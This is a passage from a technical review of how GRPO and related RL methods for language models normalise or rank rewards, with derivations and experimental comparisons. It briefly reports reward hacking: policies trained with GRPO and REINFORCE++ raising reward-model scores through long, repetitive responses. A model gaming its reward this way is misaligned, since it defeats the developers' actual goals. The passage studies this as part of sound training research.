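A real group estimates its standard deviation from a few scores, including the score of the response it judges, so the arcsine is only an approximation. Davis and Recht derive the exact objective by counting the correct responses among the other $G-1$. Call that number $s$. Given $s$, a response gets one fixed weight $b_s$ if it is correct and another, $a_s$, if it is wrong. Adding the same constant to both weights changes nothing on average, so only the difference between them matters, and

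$$\mathbb{E}[\text{update}] = \nabla_\theta p\,\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}(b_s-a_s)\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}$$

The sum is the exact weight on a gain in $p$, and it gives the group-of-8 columns in the table. For division by the standard deviation, the weights are much flatter than the arcsine predicts. A gain on a prompt with a 5% success rate counts 1.33 times as much as a gain on one with a 50% rate, compared with 2.3 times under the arcsine. This is because most groups for the hard prompt have equal scores and contribute nothing, and a mixed group of eight has a standard deviation of at least $\sqrt{7}/8$, or 0.33. As $p$ approaches zero, the weight levels off at $\sqrt{G-1}$.

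A developer can also use the formula in reverse, choosing a function $h$ and setting $b_s - a_s$ to $h'(s/(G-1))$. The resulting objective approaches $h$ as the group grows. For example, dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximates gradient ascent on the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. The small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero also affects the objective. The larger the constant, the closer training comes to gradient ascent on $p$ itself.

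### The size of one group's update

Bay and Yearick work out what the division does to a single group. Let $k$ of the $G$ responses be correct, with $0<k<G$. The group's standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Each correct response has advantage $(1-k/G)/\sigma$ and each wrong one $-(k/G)/\sigma$. Let $u$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses and $v$ the average over the wrong ones. The correct responses make up a share $k/G$ of the group, so together they contribute

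$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1-k/G}{\sigma}\;u = \sigma u$$

because $(k/G)(1-k/G)$ equals $\sigma^2$. In the same way, the wrong responses contribute $-\sigma v$, so the group's whole update is $\sigma(u-v)$. Without the division, the coefficient of $u-v$ is $\sigma^2$.

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity and describe $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ as the length of the update. This description is true only when the contrast $u-v$ has length 1, as it does in their one-parameter example. In a language model the contrast varies from group to group, so $\sigma$ is one factor in the length.

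The identity shows that dividing by the standard deviation still leaves groups with unequal weights, despite the name "normalisation". In a group of eight, the coefficient is 0.50 for an even split and 0.33 for a single success, a ratio of 1.5. Without the division, the coefficients are 0.25 and 0.11, a ratio of 2.3.

This is compatible with the table of weights, in which hard and easy prompts count for more, because those weights multiply $\nabla_\theta p$, which tends to be small when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Such prompts still account for a smaller share of GRPO's update than prompts of medium difficulty, but a larger share than they do under mean-only GRPO.

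Bay and Yearick estimate that, on the Big-Math problems, dividing by the spread raises the share of the update going to prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. The share for prompts with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. These figures assume very large groups and a one-parameter policy for each prompt. In their simulation with groups of eight, the division raised the share for the extreme prompts only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

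In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. This probably overstates the benefit. Each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one did not hinder progress on the others. Also, $\sigma$ is never more than one half, so the division at least doubles every update, which would speed up learning at a fixed learning rate even without any reweighting.

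### How large a group the arcsine needs

Bay and Yearick also ask how large a group must be before the average update comes close to its large-group value. The function $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ curves downwards, so its average over noisy estimates of $p$ falls below its value at the true $p$. Expanding it to second order, with variance $p(1-p)/G$ for the estimate, gives a relative shortfall of about $1/(8Gp(1-p))$. To keep the shortfall below $\varepsilon$, the group needs

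$$G \gtrsim \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}$$

To get 95% of the large-group update, a group needs exactly 11 responses at a 50% success rate, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. The approximation gives 10, 28 and 53, so it underestimates the group size needed for hard prompts, where groups whose responses all get the same score further reduce the average update.

Bay and Yearick present this as a way to choose the group size, but it gives only the size needed to reproduce the arcsine objective. A smaller group follows a slightly different objective that is not clearly worse. The stronger reason to use large groups on hard prompts is that they are more likely to contain a success.

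Even that benefit may disappear if larger groups mean fewer prompts per batch. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 responses per prompt with the total batch size fixed, and the learning curves were essentially the same. This suggests that the split between prompts and responses matters little at moderate batch sizes, but it does not test the formula for GRPO, because their training method, ScaleRL, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

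### Dividing by the mean

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean score. A correct response then gets the weight $(G-k)/k$ and a wrong one gets $-1$, so the update is the average gradient over the correct responses minus the average over all responses. Davis and Recht link averaging over the correct responses alone to $\log p$. Subtracting the overall average mainly reduces noise.

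The weight on a gain is $1/p$ in a very large group. Davis and Recht's sum gives the exact value for a finite one:

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}{p}$$

The weight is never more than $G-1$, so a group of eight can increase the weight on a nearly impossible prompt by a factor of at most seven. At a success rate of 5%, the weight is 6 instead of the 20 that $\log p$ would give.

Dividing by the mean score, unlike dividing by the standard deviation, gives extra weight only to hard prompts. A prompt that the policy already solves 95% of the time gets a weight of 1.05. This seems to better fit the usual reason for reweighting, which is that the policy otherwise improves too slowly on hard prompts.

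The drawback of dividing by the standard deviation or the mean is greater sensitivity to single successes. When one response in eight is correct, its weight is 0.875 without division, 2.65 when divided by the standard deviation, and 7 when divided by the mean. If the checker accepted that response by mistake, dividing by the mean amplifies the mistake most.

The phrase "maximum likelihood" gives the method some authority because $\log p$ is the standard objective in supervised learning. Davis and Recht doubt that this reasoning carries over. They note that the two objectives coincide only when a prompt has exactly one correct response, and they know of no rigorous justification for the logarithm in other cases.

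### The division as an adaptive step size

The most developed defence of GRPO's divisor is that it speeds up training. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that it sets a suitable step size for each prompt. In gradient ascent, the safe step size is inversely proportional to the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. The curvature is therefore small when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so longer steps are safe for those prompts.

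That bound alone would be a reason to divide by the variance, but the curvature can rise during the step. Ge and colleagues prove a second bound that holds throughout a neighbourhood of the current parameters. This second bound is proportional to the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation matches the step to the bound.

The result is a convergence guarantee that improves on the one for mean-only training by the factor

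$$C = \tfrac{5}{2}\times(\text{average standard deviation over prompts and training steps})$$

The guarantee is tighter when $C$ is below 1, that is, when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. In training runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, $C$ ended at 0.28 on easier problems and 0.45 on harder ones. But a tighter guarantee does not imply faster learning. During the first 100 iterations, $C$ was already below 1, yet runs with and without the division were indistinguishable.

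The proof assumes exact gradients, a simplified policy whose logits are linear in fixed features, and one correct answer per question. It also assumes that the gradients for different prompts are orthogonal, so that learning one prompt has no effect on another. Ge and colleagues checked parts of this analysis in real training. A proxy for curvature had a correlation of 0.41 with the variance of the scores at the same checkpoint. Gradients for different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start but became more coupled as training went on.

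The disagreement about division seems to depend mainly on the orthogonality assumption, which is that training on one prompt doesn't interfere with the others. If it holds, every prompt can reach its own maximum reward, and the weights affect only how fast it gets there. If prompts instead require conflicting changes to the same parameters, the weights also affect which prompts end up with less reward, so the change of objective affects the final policy.

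Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, which keeps the longer steps without changing the objective. It samples each prompt with probability proportional to its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and then divides that prompt's update by $\sigma_i$. The two factors cancel, so the average update again points along the gradient of the mean success rate. The method has to estimate $\sigma_i$ from earlier groups, so the cancellation is imperfect. It also rarely samples prompts that the policy always or never solves, which saves computation.

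### The case against dividing by the group's spread

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes the divisor. Bay and Yearick report that its developers objected to what they called a question-level difficulty bias, the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions. (Dr. GRPO also drops the factor that averages over a response's tokens, so a comparison between the complete methods changes two things at once.)

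The objection is most persuasive for easy prompts. If the aim is to answer as many questions correctly as possible, a rise from 95% to 96% is worth the same as a rise from 50% to 51%, and there is no clear reason to value the first more than twice as highly. Extra weight on hard prompts is easier to defend, because a new skill may help elsewhere.

Graded scores make the problem worse. Suppose a reward model gives two responses to one prompt 0.81 and 0.80, and two responses to another prompt 0.90 and 0.10. After the division, both pairs have advantages of +1 and -1, so a difference of 0.01 that may be noise in the reward model counts as much as a difference of 0.80. The division can also magnify a small formatting bonus when every answer in a group is wrong. With graded scores, the mean no longer determines the spread, so the account in terms of $h(p)$ no longer holds and the update is generally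 not the gradient of any objective.

REINFORCE++ keeps a divisor but calculates it over the whole batch. The reason, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, is that optimising too hard within a single prompt can encourage reward hacking and harm generalisation, especially when the responses are similar. A batch divisor applies the same factor to every prompt in the step, so it controls the size of the update without favouring prompts by difficulty. A tiny spread within one group also cannot inflate that group's advantages.

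A trainer can subtract each group's mean and still divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Some implementations compute that standard deviation from the raw scores, so it includes the differences between easy and hard prompts. Others compute it after subtracting the group means, which leaves only the differences within groups and gives a smaller divisor.

Davis and Recht favor neither GRPO nor plain REINFORCE. They compare the choice to that between logistic loss and hinge loss, two standard ways of training a classifier. With enough data, both losses yield similar classifiers, and the better one depends on the task. The comparison fits their ideal case, in which the model can eventually solve every prompt. It also puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that dividing by the standard deviation is right in general.

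### What the optimiser cancels

Experiments on this question are hard to interpret without knowing how the optimiser responds to the scale of the rewards. AdamW, the usual choice, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying every reward by 10 should change almost nothing.

Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for GRPO and its relatives when training has no KL penalty and the stability constant in AdamW's denominator is negligible. PyTorch sets this constant to $10^{-8}$ by default, but some reinforcement-learning code uses $10^{-5}$, which can be comparable in size to small gradients. Khatri and colleagues set it to $10^{-15}$.

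With a KL penalty, the scale of the advantages matters again, because the penalty's gradient does not change with the rewards. Larger advantages make the penalty relatively weaker. For scores of 0 or 1, removing GRPO's divisor at least halves the advantages, so a developer who keeps the same penalty coefficient also makes the penalty at least twice as strong relative to the rewards. A better or worse result could then come from the stronger penalty rather than from the change in difficulty weighting.

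The proof covers a single factor applied to all rewards throughout training. A per-prompt divisor does more than that, but AdamW still removes most of the part that prompts have in common. The remaining effect is the relative weighting of the mixed groups in the batch. Their divisors range from $\sqrt{G-1}/G$ for a single success or failure to $1/2$ for an even split, so the division can change the relative weight of two groups by at most

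$$\frac{G}{2\sqrt{G-1}}$$

The limit is 1.15 for groups of four, 1.5 for groups of eight, 2.1 for groups of 16 and 4.0 for groups of 64. It is small at the usual group sizes, and many batches won't reach it. Experiments with groups of eight should show a modest effect, if any.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained Qwen models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They mostly used four responses per puzzle, at the low end of this range, and followed Dr. GRPO in leaving out the division. With right-or-wrong scores and groups of four, that choice would hardly have changed the weights. But their reward also included 0.1 for correct formatting, and dividing by the standard deviation would have made a formatting difference among wrong answers as influential as a difference in correctness.

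### Experiments that found little difference

*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, compares dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by that of a minibatch (the responses used for one parameter update), and not dividing. It reports no significant difference in benchmark performance or in the growth of response length. Mistral used the minibatch version from then on.

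The training data may explain the result. Mistral had kept only mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty, discarding those a model never solved or solved too often. Together with checks for faulty reference answers, this cut 501,000 problems to 38,000. The filter removed many of the prompts on which the three methods would differ most. Mistral also used no KL penalty, so AdamW, if that was the optimiser, would have cancelled most of the difference in scale.

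Khatri and colleagues made the same comparison with much more computation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Polaris-53K, a set of mathematics problems, with 48 prompts per batch, 16 responses per prompt and scores of +1 or -1. Runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours gave similar results for all three methods. They chose the batch-level divisor because they considered it theoretically sound and "marginally better".

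Khatri and colleagues then repeated the test at 16,000 GPU-hours, using the complete ScaleRL method with the per-prompt divisor put back. To compare runs, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's success rate on 1,000 held-out problems and estimated the ceiling it was approaching. The ceilings were within 0.02 of each other, the margin of error they had estimated from three repeated runs. They conclude that normalisation mainly affects how efficiently a run uses computation and has little effect on its final success rate.

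This is the strongest evidence that the choice rarely matters much in long runs. But it covers less than the computing budget suggests, because ScaleRL permanently drops a prompt once its recorded success rate reaches 90%. The long runs therefore hardly tested the extra weight GRPO gives to easy prompts, which is the hardest part of its weighting to justify.

### Experiments that found a difference

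Liu and colleagues trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3 on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem, and tested the models on six benchmarks. Not dividing by the standard deviation made training more stable and more effective on easy problems but made little difference on hard ones.

The proposed explanation is that the policy soon answers almost all the easy problems correctly, so the spread of their scores becomes very small, and dividing by it produces very large updates. On hard problems the spread stays high, so the divisor stays moderate.

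The experiment is less relevant to GRPO than it first appears, because Liu and colleagues removed the standard deviation of the batch. A batch-wide divisor cannot create a difficulty bias within a step, so the result is about the size of updates over time. The paper also describes the baseline inconsistently, as a batch mean in the text and a group mean in the formula.

In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues subtracted the group mean in every run and varied only the divisor. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation clearly outperformed dividing by the group's for both model sizes. They attribute this to smaller updates, which is plausible because the batch divisor is usually larger. The variance of a batch's raw scores equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them. This comparison did not include a run with no divisor. Together, the two experiments support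 using a batch divisor over a group divisor, but they also indicate that even a batch divisor can become dangerously small once the training set is nearly solved.

Ge and colleagues found the opposite order in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on grade-school problems from GSM8K. Every run used groups of eight and subtracted the group mean. The table gives accuracy after 500 iterations, averaged over three random seeds.

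| Divisor | GSM8K, easier problems | GSM8K, harder problems | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

The standard deviation across seeds was between 0.4 and 1.5 points, so the group divisor's lead over no divisor is probably real. Difficulty weighting cannot explain all of that lead, because the batch divisor, which applies one factor to every prompt in a step, also beat no division by 1.0 to 1.6 points, roughly 40% to 50% of the group divisor's lead. That part is either noise or an effect of how the divisor changes during training, which AdamW does not fully cancel.

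The advantage also disappeared in a larger model. Ge and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 MATH problems, again with three seeds, and measured accuracy on those same problems. Averaged over the last evaluations, accuracy was 85.9% with the group divisor, 85.4% with the batch divisor and 86.1% without a divisor. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.6 points. IS-GRPO, which chooses informative prompts, reached 87.1%, which suggests that this choice helped more than rescaling the updates.

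A second 7-billion-parameter run used harder MATH problems and tested the model on the AMC competition. Dividing by the group's spread scored about 2 points higher than dividing by the batch's spread and 6 points higher than not dividing. This is weak evidence because each method had only one seed and the benchmark is small.

### Why the results disagree

Ge and colleagues attribute their mixed results to the range of problem difficulty. The 7-billion-parameter model could already solve 68% of its 256 training problems at the start. Few problems still produced groups with both correct and incorrect answers, and those had similar success rates, so dividing by the spread barely changed their relative weights. In the 1.5-billion-parameter runs, the methods' results overlapped for 100 iterations and separated only as success rates spread out. The explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at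 it after seeing the results, and the two experiments also differed in model size, batch size and training data.

Ge and colleagues' results have an unresolved conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that a batch divisor beat a group divisor on both easy and hard problems. The two studies used different models and data. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, while Ge and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for the small model and $5\times10^{-6}$ for the large one. Ge and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters, small sets of added parameters, and left the original weights unchanged. A change in the size or timing of updates could help in one of these settings and cause instability in the other.

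Tuning the learning rate for only one method can also make that method look better than it is. Ge and colleagues tried five learning rates with each divisor on the small model, then reported every method at the rate that worked best without a divisor. This should favour the runs without a divisor, so the group divisor's lead is more credible. They also report that the results were qualitatively similar when each method used its own best rate. Liu and colleagues used a single rate throughout, so the group divisor might have achieved some of the batch divisor's success at a lower rate.

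The length of training may matter most. On the harder GSM8K problems, dividing by the group's spread led not dividing by about 7 points at iteration 300 and 2.9 points at iteration 500. A temporary lead would make sense if division mainly changes the order in which a model learns its prompts, and it is consistent with the matching ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found after 16,000 GPU-hours. Division may therefore give a developer with a small budget a benefit that a longer run would largely erase.

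## Replacing scores with ranks

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of a group's scores but keeps their relative spacing. Ranking discards the spacing too, so only the order of the responses affects the update. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, propose one of the simplest versions, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, which changes only GRPO's advantage. The full procedure, with a rule for ties that they leave open, is:

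1. Score the $G$ responses to a prompt.
2. Sort them from highest to lowest and number the places from 1 to $G$.
3. Give responses with equal scores the average of the places they occupy.
4. Assign +2 to first place, -2 to last place, and evenly spaced values to the places between.
5. Use these values as the advantages in the ordinary GRPO update.

For a response in place $\rho_i$, the advantage is

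$$A_i = 2-(\rho_i-1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

On the four responses from the running example, this gives:

| Response | Raw score | Minus the group mean | GRPO advantage | Place | GOPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | -0.13 | -0.70 | 4 | -2.00 |
| B | 0.52 | -0.11 | -0.59 | 3 | -0.67 |
| C | 0.55 | -0.08 | -0.43 | 2 | +0.67 |
| D | 0.95 | +0.32 | +1.72 | 1 | +2.00 |

Ranking changes response C's reward from negative to positive, because C ranks second of four. If the aim is a higher average score, encouraging C is counterproductive, because its score of 0.55 is below the group's average.

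### Wins minus losses

The formula has an equivalent form that is easier to reason about. Let $W_i$ be the number of groupmates that response $i$ beats and $L_i$ the number that beat it. Without ties, $\rho_i-1$ equals $L_i$, and $W_i+L_i$ equals $G-1$. Therefore

$$A_i = 2-\frac{4L_i}{G-1} = \frac{2(W_i+L_i)-4L_i}{G-1} = \frac{2}{G-1}\,(W_i-L_i)$$

Response C beats two others and loses to one, which gives $2/3$.

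Wins and losses stay the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores, such as taking logarithms, adding 10, or stretching only the top of the range. GRPO's advantages stay the same only when the scores are shifted or multiplied by a positive constant. If D's score fell from 0.95 to 0.56, C's advantage would go from -0.43 to +0.73 under GRPO but stay at +0.67 under GOPO.

Because of this invariance, ranking can turn a trivial difference into a full-sized update, as dividing by the group's spread can. Unlike that division, ranking also discards the relative sizes of the gaps within a group. B and C differ by 0.03 and C and D by 0.40, but both pairs end up 1.33 apart.

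### Ties

If response $i$ ties with $T_i$ others, its average place is $1+L_i+T_i/2$. Substituting this into GOPO's formula gives the same expression, $2(W_i-L_i)/(G-1)$, so a tie counts as neither a win nor a loss.

Now suppose that $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct and the scores are simply right or wrong. Each correct response beats the $G-k$ wrong ones and loses to none, so its advantage is $2(G-k)/(G-1)$. Its leave-one-out advantage is

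$$1-\frac{k-1}{G-1} = \frac{G-k}{G-1}$$

which is half as large. The same holds for wrong responses, with $-2k/(G-1)$ against $-k/(G-1)$. Ranking right-or-wrong scores with averaged ties is therefore the same as using twice the leave-one-out advantage. The average update follows the mean success rate, with none of the extra weight that GRPO gives to very hard and very easy prompts, and silent groups stay silent.

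An ordinary sorting routine puts equal scores in an arbitrary order, often their order in the list, and the formula then gives them different rewards. If one of eight responses is correct, it gets +2. The seven wrong ones should get -0.29 each, but they get 1.43, 0.86, 0.29, -0.29, -0.86, -1.43 and -2, so training encourages three wrong answers. If all eight are wrong, their rewards range from +2 to -2 when they should all be zero.

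If the order in the list is unrelated to the text, these errors cancel over many samples and only add noise. The noise could be considerable, though, because with right-or-wrong scores, all the responses in a group often get the same score. An order that depends on the text would be worse. For example, a trainer might store responses in the order in which they finish, which would put short ones first, and breaking ties by position would then unintentionally reward short responses. Choi and colleagues used reward models with finely graded scores, where ties should be rare, but anyone who applies their formula to a checker's output needs an explicit rule for ties.

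### Ranking across a batch

The methods so far rank the responses to one prompt. If a whole batch is ranked together, the ranks also depend on how hard each prompt is. In the earlier batch of two prompts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 on the easy one and 0.2 and 0.1 on the hard one, ranking all four responses gives +2, +0.67, -0.67 and -2. As with the batch mean, this reinforces the worse answer to the easy prompt and discourages the better answer to the hard one.

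With the batch mean, these unwanted pushes always cancel on average. With ranks, they cancel only if the two prompts' scores never overlap, because each cross-prompt comparison then has the same result regardless of the response. If the scores overlap, a response earns extra credit for exceeding scores that are common on other prompts, which changes the objective. With a reward model, the cross-prompt order may be meaningless, because training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. In a batch like Choi and colleagues', with 128 prompts and eight responses to each, only 7 of a response's 1,023 comparisons would be with responses to the same prompt.

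### Is the order more reliable than the gaps?

The main argument for ranks is that reward models are trained on comparisons. Choi and colleagues reason that such a model is better at predicting which of two responses people prefer than at measuring how much they prefer it, so the update should use only the order of the responses.

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, support this with a derivation. For a pair whose scores differ by $\delta$ in favour of the preferred response, the standard training loss is $\log(1+e^{-\delta})$. Its derivative is $\sigma(\delta)-1$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is negative for every finite $\delta$, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. Without another restraint, scores can grow very large, and one extreme score can then distort the group's mean and standard deviation.

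The derivation assumes that the label always favours the same response. If a share $q$ of people prefer the first response and the rest prefer the second, the derivative of the average loss is $\sigma(\delta)-q$. This reaches zero at a finite gap:

$$\delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

In a well-fitted reward model, the gap between two responses' scores gives the log-odds that a person would prefer one to the other. A gap of 2 means an 88% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 0.03 means a chance barely above 50%, but ranking treats the two gaps alike. The case for ranks is strongest when the reward model is overconfident, which is likely if it has seen only one label for each pair. A developer can check for overconfidence by comparing the predicted probabilities with people's choices on held-out pairs. The order also has to be right. *GRRM* (2026) points out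 that a ranking error in a group pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

### GOPO compared with GRPO

Choi and colleagues tested both methods on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, open-ended chat, and following instructions with constraints that a program can check. For summaries and chat, GPT-5 compared outputs from the two policies at the same training step on five criteria, and the majority decided the winner. The table shows GOPO's reported win rates, averaged over three sampling temperatures.

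| Model size | Summaries, all checkpoints | Summaries, last checkpoint | Chat, all checkpoints | Chat, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 55% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 4 billion | 53% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| 8 billion | 57% | 56% | 53% | 57% |

The advantage is small but fairly consistent, with individual results between 46% and 62%. On the instruction-following benchmark, GOPO reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints.

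The larger claim is that GOPO matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it did so at step 100 of 200 for summaries and step 125 for chat. GPT-5 rated GOPO's outputs at those steps about equal to those of the final GRPO policy.

Part of this speed may come from larger updates. GRPO's advantages have a mean square of exactly 1. GOPO's differences $W_i-L_i$ take the values $G-1$, $G-3$ and so on down to $-(G-1)$, which have a mean square of $(G^2-1)/3$. Multiplying by the square of $2/(G-1)$ gives

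$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i^2 = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

This is 1.71 for a group of eight, so a typical GOPO advantage is $\sqrt{1.71}$, or 1.31, times as large as a typical GRPO advantage. Choi and colleagues derive the same ratio and connect it to their finding that GOPO moves away from the reference model faster. (Their theorem concerns how much the gradient varies around its mean, so it shows that the updates are noisier as well as larger.)

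In the simplest case, steps 1.31 times as long would cover the same path in 76% of the steps, which would explain about half of the reported saving. AdamW would cancel most of the change in scale, but the KL penalty would still be weaker relative to the rewards, which can let the policy gain reward faster. When the policies are compared at equal steps, the GOPO policy has also moved further than the GRPO policy. A fairer test would divide GOPO's advantages by 1.31 or compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

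The win rates do not establish whether GOPO only speeds up training. With the 4-billion-parameter model, GOPO's average win rate on summaries fell from 55% in the first half of training to 51% in the second, as expected if it is only faster. But with the 8-billion-parameter model, its lead on chat grew slightly.

Choi and colleagues also argue that GOPO is more robust in large groups, because its advantages never exceed 2 while GRPO's largest advantage can grow with $G$. But GRPO's gradient need not grow with its largest advantage. Its advantages have a mean square of 1, so their average size is at most 1. If no response's gradient is longer than $C$, GRPO's update is therefore never longer than $C$.

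### When ties count as wins

Another ranking method makes the advantages smaller than GRPO's. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, score each response by the fraction of its group, including itself, that it equals or beats, then subtract the group's mean score. If no responses tie, the result is GOPO's advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/(4G)$, so the two methods push the policy in the same direction.

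With ties they differ, because "equals or beats" counts a tie as a win. Suppose a share $q$ of the group is correct. Correct responses get a shaped reward of 1, wrong ones get $1-q$, and the mean is $q+(1-q)^2$. After subtraction, the advantages are

$$q(1-q)\ \text{ for correct responses},\qquad -q^2\ \text{ for wrong ones}$$

These are the mean-only GRPO advantages, $1-q$ and $-q$, multiplied by the group's success rate $q$. In a very large group, the average update is $p\,\nabla_\theta p$, so training follows the gradient of $p^2/2$ and gives hard prompts the least weight. By Davis and Recht's exact sum for a group of eight, a gain in success rate counts 3.1 times as much on a prompt with a 50% success rate as on one with a 5% rate, and 5.2 times as much on a prompt with a 95% rate. Counting each tie as half a win would remove this effect.

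Replacing scores with ranks did no obvious harm in Zhu and colleagues' experiment on mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on ranks averaged 47.4 over five benchmarks, against 47.0 with GRPO. It scored 3.3 points lower on AIME 2024, but that is a difference of one problem out of 30.

The method did better on tasks with a learned reward model, where exact ties are rare. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's outputs with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. Averaged over an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rates were:

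| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 58.3% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| Group Preference Reward Shaping | 63.0% | 65.0% |

REINFORCE++ came within a point of the ranking method in two of the four combinations of model and task, so the results varied a good deal around the averages. When Zhu and colleagues varied the size of the reward model from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the ranking method's results changed less than those of the other two. Models trained with GRPO and REINFORCE++ raised their reward-model scores considerably, but largely by writing long, repetitive responses.

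Smaller advantages may also explain this resistance to reward hacking. A typical advantage is about 0.29 under Group Preference Reward Shaping, compared with 1 under GRPO. At the same penalty coefficient, the KL penalty is therefore about 3.5 times as strong relative to the rewards, which would by itself restrain the policy from drifting towards long responses. But the size of the advantages is unlikely to explain everything. GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's and Zhu and colleagues' are much smaller, yet both methods beat GRPO. This is some evidence that using the order of the responses itself helps.

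### LamPO: comparing pairs but keeping the gaps

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LamPO*, also compare every pair in the group, but their method keeps the size of each difference. The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(R_i-R_j)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\tau}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the log-probability of the whole response under the policy that generated it, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Because the reward gaps remain, rescaling the scores changes the update. When $\tau$ is very large, every weight $\sigma$ approaches one half and the formula gives half the leave-one-out advantage.

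The default temperature is 1.5, and the log-probabilities of long responses can easily differ by tens. Most weights will then be close to 0 or 1, so each response is effectively compared only with groupmates to which the policy assigned a lower probability. Suppose a group has one correct and one wrong response. If the correct response's log-probability is lower by 10, it gets about +0.001 and the wrong one about -0.999. If it is higher by 10, the correct response gets about +0.999 and the wrong one about -0.001. LamPO therefore does little to directly reinforce correct answers that are improbable under the policy, which seems a drawback when the aim is to learn something new.

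In the reported tests, LamPO raised the average score over four mathematics and science benchmarks from 51.4 to 53.6 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 75.4 to 77.1 for a 4-billion-parameter one, and from 55.4 to 56.9 for Phi-4-mini. But LamPO also added a reward for overlapping with the wording of a reference solution. When Yuan and colleagues trained the smallest model without this bonus, its score on MATH-500 fell from 90.2 to 89.2, about the same as GRPO's 89.3, though it still led GRPO by 3.3 points on AIME 2024. Weighting pairs may therefore help, but the evidence is weaker than the main results suggest.

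### Reviving silent groups

The overlap bonus provides a training signal when every response to a prompt is wrong. Niu and colleagues use a ranking for the same purpose. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), adds a Ranking Reward Model that ranks four responses together. For a group of eight, RLRR ranks two sets of four and then merges the rankings. Correct responses always rank above wrong ones, and shorter correct responses rank above longer ones, with lengths compared in steps of 2,048 tokens. Otherwise, responses follow the Ranking Reward Model's order.

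RLRR turns the final places into rewards in one of two ways. The pure version gives place $\rho$ the reward $(G-\rho)/(G-1)$, which is the share of groupmates beaten. GOPO's advantage is four times this minus two, so after centring they differ only in scale. The hybrid version keeps the checker's score $s$ of 0 or 1 and adds a small correction:

$$s+0.1\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{G}{\rho}-1\right)$$

The correction is almost 0.1 for first place and zero for last place, so a wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one. In a group of eight wrong answers, the rewards differ only by this correction. If the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, the resulting advantages range from about +1.1 to -1.6.

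Ranking alone would encourage some wrong answers, so RLRR limits the advantages. A wrong answer's advantage can be at most +0.001, and a correct answer's must be at least -0.001. When every answer in a group is wrong, training then makes the worst ones less likely and barely affects the others. When every answer is correct, it makes the best ones more likely.

This limit gives silent groups a useful signal even if the ranking is random. Suppose the wrong answers in an all-wrong group get an average weight of $-c$, whatever they say. The group's average contribution to the update is

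$$-\frac{c}{G}\,\nabla_\theta(1-p)^G = c\,(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

which raises the success rate. All-correct groups similarly contribute $c\,p^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta p$. Part of RLRR's effect is thus to judge silent groups against a fixed standard of correctness, which needs no ranking model.

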